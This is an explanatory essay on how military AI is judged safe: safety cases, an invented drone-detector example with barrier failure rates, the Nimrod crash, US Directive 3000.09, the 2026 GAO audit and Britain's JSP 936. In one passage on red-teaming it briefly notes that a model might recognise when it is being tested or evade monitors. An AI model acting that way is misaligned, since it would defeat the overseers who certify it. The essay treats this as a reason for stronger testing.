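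Britain's safety regulator combines the two approaches. It normally treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about one in a million. Between those levels, it expects people to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

That would be a sensible model for military AI, although in war the sacrifice includes soldiers' lives and military advantage, which are much harder to value than a camera. The test is most useful for cheap precautions. A drone maker could hardly argue that the cost of fitting a recorder was grossly disproportionate, even if the drone already met its risk threshold.

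### Do capability tests and red-teaming show that a system is safe?

Khlaaf and West argued in April 2025 that AI companies and their allies were replacing established military safety checks with weaker ones. Capability tests measure what a general model can do, such as solving puzzles. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and developers then adjust the model to prevent them. Neither method starts from the particular job the system will do and the place where it will be used. Aviation regulators certify a type of aircraft against the rules for that type, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can find targets in intercepted phone calls.

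Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to assess general-purpose models for defence. The task force took the capability approach. A new cell meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation" later replaced it, and Khlaaf and West found few details of how that cell would carry out tests.

They also object to how companies use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The risk threshold must be set before the case is made, because the case has to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described a target that developers would set on the basis of a safety case. A developer who chooses the target while making the case can choose one that the model already meets.

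Khlaaf and West are right that general scores can't replace tests for a particular use, but they undervalue red-teaming. Engineers who analyse hazards can only assess the ones they have thought of, while people trying to break a system may find others, such as a paint pattern that hides a tank. Capability tests also matter if a ministry builds on a model that might recognise when it is being tested or evade monitors. The claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data is too strong for current general models, though unfamiliar conditions still cause many errors. The safety case should include the results of red-teaming as doubts that the engineers have to answer.

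### Is a human crew the right comparison?

Many people would call a system safe enough if it made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. If a ministry withholds the system, those people will keep doing the job and making mistakes. The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) allows a project to argue that the risk is no greater than before when AI replaces human decisions or older technology.

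Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so engineers should treat it like any other dangerous technology. They also point to research on self-driving cars, where comparisons with human drivers have been used to excuse unreliable software.

Comparing the overall error rates of human crews and software can mislead, because the two fail in different ways. Suppose human gun crews fire by mistake at one friendly aircraft in 1,000, whatever its type, and software does so at one in 2,000. The software makes half as many mistakes overall, but if all of them involve air ambulances, which make up one in 100 friendly aircraft, it fires at one ambulance in 20. That is 50 times the human crews' rate for ambulances.

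A ministry should still consider human performance, because it can't tell how much harm it does by withholding a system unless it knows how well people do the job now. The comparison works better as a minimum. A ministry should need a very good reason to use a system that does worse than a trained crew in the same conditions, and a system that does better should still have to meet the risk threshold. The ministry should compare total mistakes as well as error rates, because an army with faster software may attack many more targets.

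### A safety case for a drone detector

An invented example shows how a safety case works. An air force wants to defend an airbase with a gun that shoots down small drones. Software analyses data from a radar and a camera, points the gun at anything it classifies as a drone, and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The worst likely accident is that the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone and the operator shoots at the aircraft.

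The engineers claim that the chance of the gun firing at a crewed aircraft is no more than one in 10,000 a year. The claim covers only one version of the software, at one base, in airspace closed to civil flights. About 500 crewed aircraft come within range each year, so the chance for each one must be no more than one in five million.

Testing the whole system to that level would take about 15 million clean passes by aircraft. The engineers instead test three barriers, all of which must fail before the gun fires at an aircraft.

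| Barrier | Evidence | Failure rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises that the aircraft is not a drone | 3,000 passes without an error | 1 in 1,000 |
| A lock disables the gun when the aircraft's transponder replies | 1,500 tests without a failure | 1 in 500 |
| The operator declines to fire | 20 wrong decisions in 300 false alerts during ordinary shifts | 1 in 10 |

If the barriers fail independently, the engineers can multiply these rates, which gives exactly one in five million. An independent assessor then looks for reasons the claim might be false, which safety engineers call "defeaters".

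The assessor would probably start with fog. The operator and the software use the same camera picture, which in fog may show an aircraft as a small dark smudge. If the operator then always agrees with the software, only two barriers are left, and the chance of firing at a given aircraft rises to one in 500,000. If every day were foggy, the yearly chance would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit. The engineers could give the operator a separate thermal camera, or the air force could forbid firing in poor visibility.

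Battle damage could also make two barriers fail at once. A damaged plane may have a dead transponder and fly low and slowly, which makes it look more like a drone. The transponder had probably failed on the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The air force could send damaged aircraft home along a corridor that the gun cannot point into because a metal stop blocks its movement.

The engineers may be unable to resolve some doubts. For example, an enemy might fly drones close behind landing aircraft, and nobody can estimate in advance how often that will happen. The safety case should list that doubt as unresolved, so that the official who approves the gun has to either accept it explicitly or refuse approval.

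The approval should also state when it lapses. To check the claim of one shootdown in 10,000 years without waiting for a shootdown, the air force should count near misses, meaning every crewed aircraft that the software classifies as a drone, even if the lock or the operator prevents a shot. If the claim is true, near misses should happen no more than once every two years on average, and the chance of three in one year is only about 1.4 per cent. The approval should therefore lapse at the third near miss in any year. It should also lapse if developers change the software, the base receives a new type of aircraft, the airspace reopens or the recorder stops working.

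This safety case covers only one danger. The air force would need others for dangers such as shells landing in a nearby village. It would also need separate evidence that the gun stops drones, because a gun that never fires would meet the safety claim.

### Letting each stage earn the next

The air force could collect much of its evidence by introducing the gun in stages. In the first stage, the software runs at 12 bases without being connected to a gun and records what it would have done. At 500 aircraft a year per base, the trial covers 3,000 in six months, which is enough for the first row of the table if the software makes no errors. The existing defences stay in place, so this stage leads to few deaths.

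If the record is clean, the air force connects a gun to the system at one base, keeps an operator in control, and measures how often operators approve false alerts after months of routine work. It then extends the system to other bases where conditions match.

Letting the gun fire without an operator would remove one barrier, so another would have to become ten times as reliable. If that were the software, the air force would need about 30,000 clean passes, which would take five years to collect at 12 bases. It could collect them faster at more bases, or allow unsupervised fire only during hours when no friendly aircraft are flying.

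Staged fielding resembles ordinary military practice. Khlaaf and West describe field testing as a progression from war games and simulation to live-force operations, with more testing after deployment. But the early stages provide little evidence about an enemy who hasn't started looking for the system's weaknesses. People may also treat each stage as a formality, because the ministry has spent more money and trained more crews by the time it begins. To guard against this, the ministry should write down what would justify moving forward, and what would send the system back a stage, before it sees any results.

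A base already under attack could skip the silent stage and start with an operator and tight limits on where the gun points.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft less than two years before, and the defence ministry had accepted it.

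The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger. The people who wrote the actual safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm it. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's project team and QinetiQ, which was meant to provide independent advice.

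Khlaaf and West say that engineers dealt with this kind of bias long ago by writing defeaters into safety cases. That's too optimistic, because a defeater helps only if somebody wants to find it and somebody else reads it. The Nimrod file contained many open questions, and the ministry accepted it anyway. A ministry could easily accept a general-purpose model with excellent test scores and millions of satisfied users in the same way as an aircraft with 30 years of service.

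Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, readable and focused on the main risks. He also called for a stronger and more independent regulator, and in 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which can stop unsafe flying. A better format for safety cases would probably have achieved much less without a regulator that had this power.

### Who approves autonomous weapons in the United States?

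The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It also requires new tests whenever the system changes, including through machine learning. It sets no maximum error rate.

Under the 2023 text, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service. A similar group must approve it before formal development starts. The deputy secretary can waive the officials' review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

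Many weapons do not need review by these officials, because the directive exempts weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person, and supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden missile or drone attacks. The drone-detecting gun would therefore be exempt if an operator chose its targets, and probably also if it fired by itself under supervision. Software that recommends targets to officers is not a weapon under the directive, so a system like Maven does not need the senior review either.

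Much depends on how "autonomous weapons" is defined, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. Tan favours updating the definitions over replacing them. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but the approval process itself is department policy, the kind of policy that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive.

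Congress has given more legal protection to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which it created in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the trials were adequate and the weapon worked. A major programme can't move to full production until the director has submitted that report. The director can delay full production but can't forbid it. A small AI tool may never come under the office's oversight.

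In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to give up its contractors. He said it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties stayed the same, so about half as many staff now have to examine the evidence.

Hegseth has been building organisations to get autonomous systems into service. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he created a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. He then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One of Hegseth's own memos is meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy'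 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). There is a good case for speed in counter-drone defence, where delay can quickly lead to deaths, but the 2023 directive already gives these weapons its widest exemption.

### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report examines how ten Pentagon projects, including automatic target recognition, apply the department's tenets for "responsible AI". A May 2021 memorandum set out six of these tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

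NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of a survey of one official from each project:

- Four said that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

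EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four teams said they had identified no risks. These teams may be more worrying than the ones that did identify risks, since those teams had at least looked for them. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the finding.

The auditors also found that most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and that nine of the ten defence organisations in the survey had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

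GAO warned that its sample can't be generalised to the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, a result of three officials out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's memorandum on speed, so it can't show what the memorandum changed.

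Staffing figures, which don't depend on the survey, show that the division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The council that is supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The office in charge now reports to an under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

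The tenets are a weak safeguard even when people follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. An official who thinks a project departs from them can complain, but probably can't stop it for that reason alone. GAO recommended a clear charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

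### Britain's rules on dependable AI

JSP 936 covers far more than the American directive. It applies to autonomous weapons, but also to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, recommends courses of action or helps with personnel decisions, so it would cover a British equivalent of Maven. The ministry excludes low-risk office tools.

Every use of AI gets a risk rating based on how likely and how serious the harm would be with the safeguards in place. The organisation running the project can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and the most serious go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The rating assumes that the safeguards work as intended, so a project team that overestimates its operators, as Boeing overestimated pilots, could rate the risk too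 low and keep the decision at too low a level.

The Ministry of Defence asks for evidence close to what a good safety case would contain. Projects must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and test it throughout them, including unusual cases near the limits. They must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. The data for the final check must be separate from the training data. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour along with the new, and users must monitor the system's performance and its surroundings.

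The ministry's written rules also require users to halt an AI system safely if it is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and to keep it halted until they can manage the risk. If the evidence will always be too unreliable for the risk involved, "AI must not be adopted". Each major defence organisation must send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

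| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Three senior officials, for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | An official, committee or minister, depending on the risk |
| Main evidence | Realistic trials against countermeasures | Trials inside and outside the intended conditions, then monitoring |
| Who can refuse | Any of the three, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Whoever has to approve that level of risk |
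| Software that recommends targets | Outside the directive | Covered |
| Maximum error rate | None | None |

On paper the British rules are better, mainly because they cover decision-support software and require monitoring. But they leave a lot to judgement. The ministry declines to set a scale of dependability, and the official who owns a risk decides whether the evidence is adequate. An official who is very uncertain must understand the uncertainty and tell the people involved, but the directive doesn't require them to withhold the system. A project that can't meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. Large or risky projects "should" have independent ethics assurance, but the ministry doesn't make this compulsory.

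The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet in November 2024. Every major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), as reported in UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry has also issued a handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as an important guide to the evidence suppliers will have to produce. Neither the appointments nor the handbook shows whether anybody has refused a system. The ministry is also reporting on itself in *Laying the Groundwork*, whereas GAO works for Congress, so American practice may look worse partly because an outsider examined it.

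Britain's defence ministry has also sped up its buying. Since April 2026 it has bought software and AI through a three-month fast-track process, compared with an earlier average of six and a half years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Three months would be too short even for the silent stage of the drone-detector example, but that need not matter if the ministry decides separately whether to buy a system and whether to let it fire. It could buy the detector in three months, run it without a gun for six, and connect the gun only when the detector's record justified doing so.
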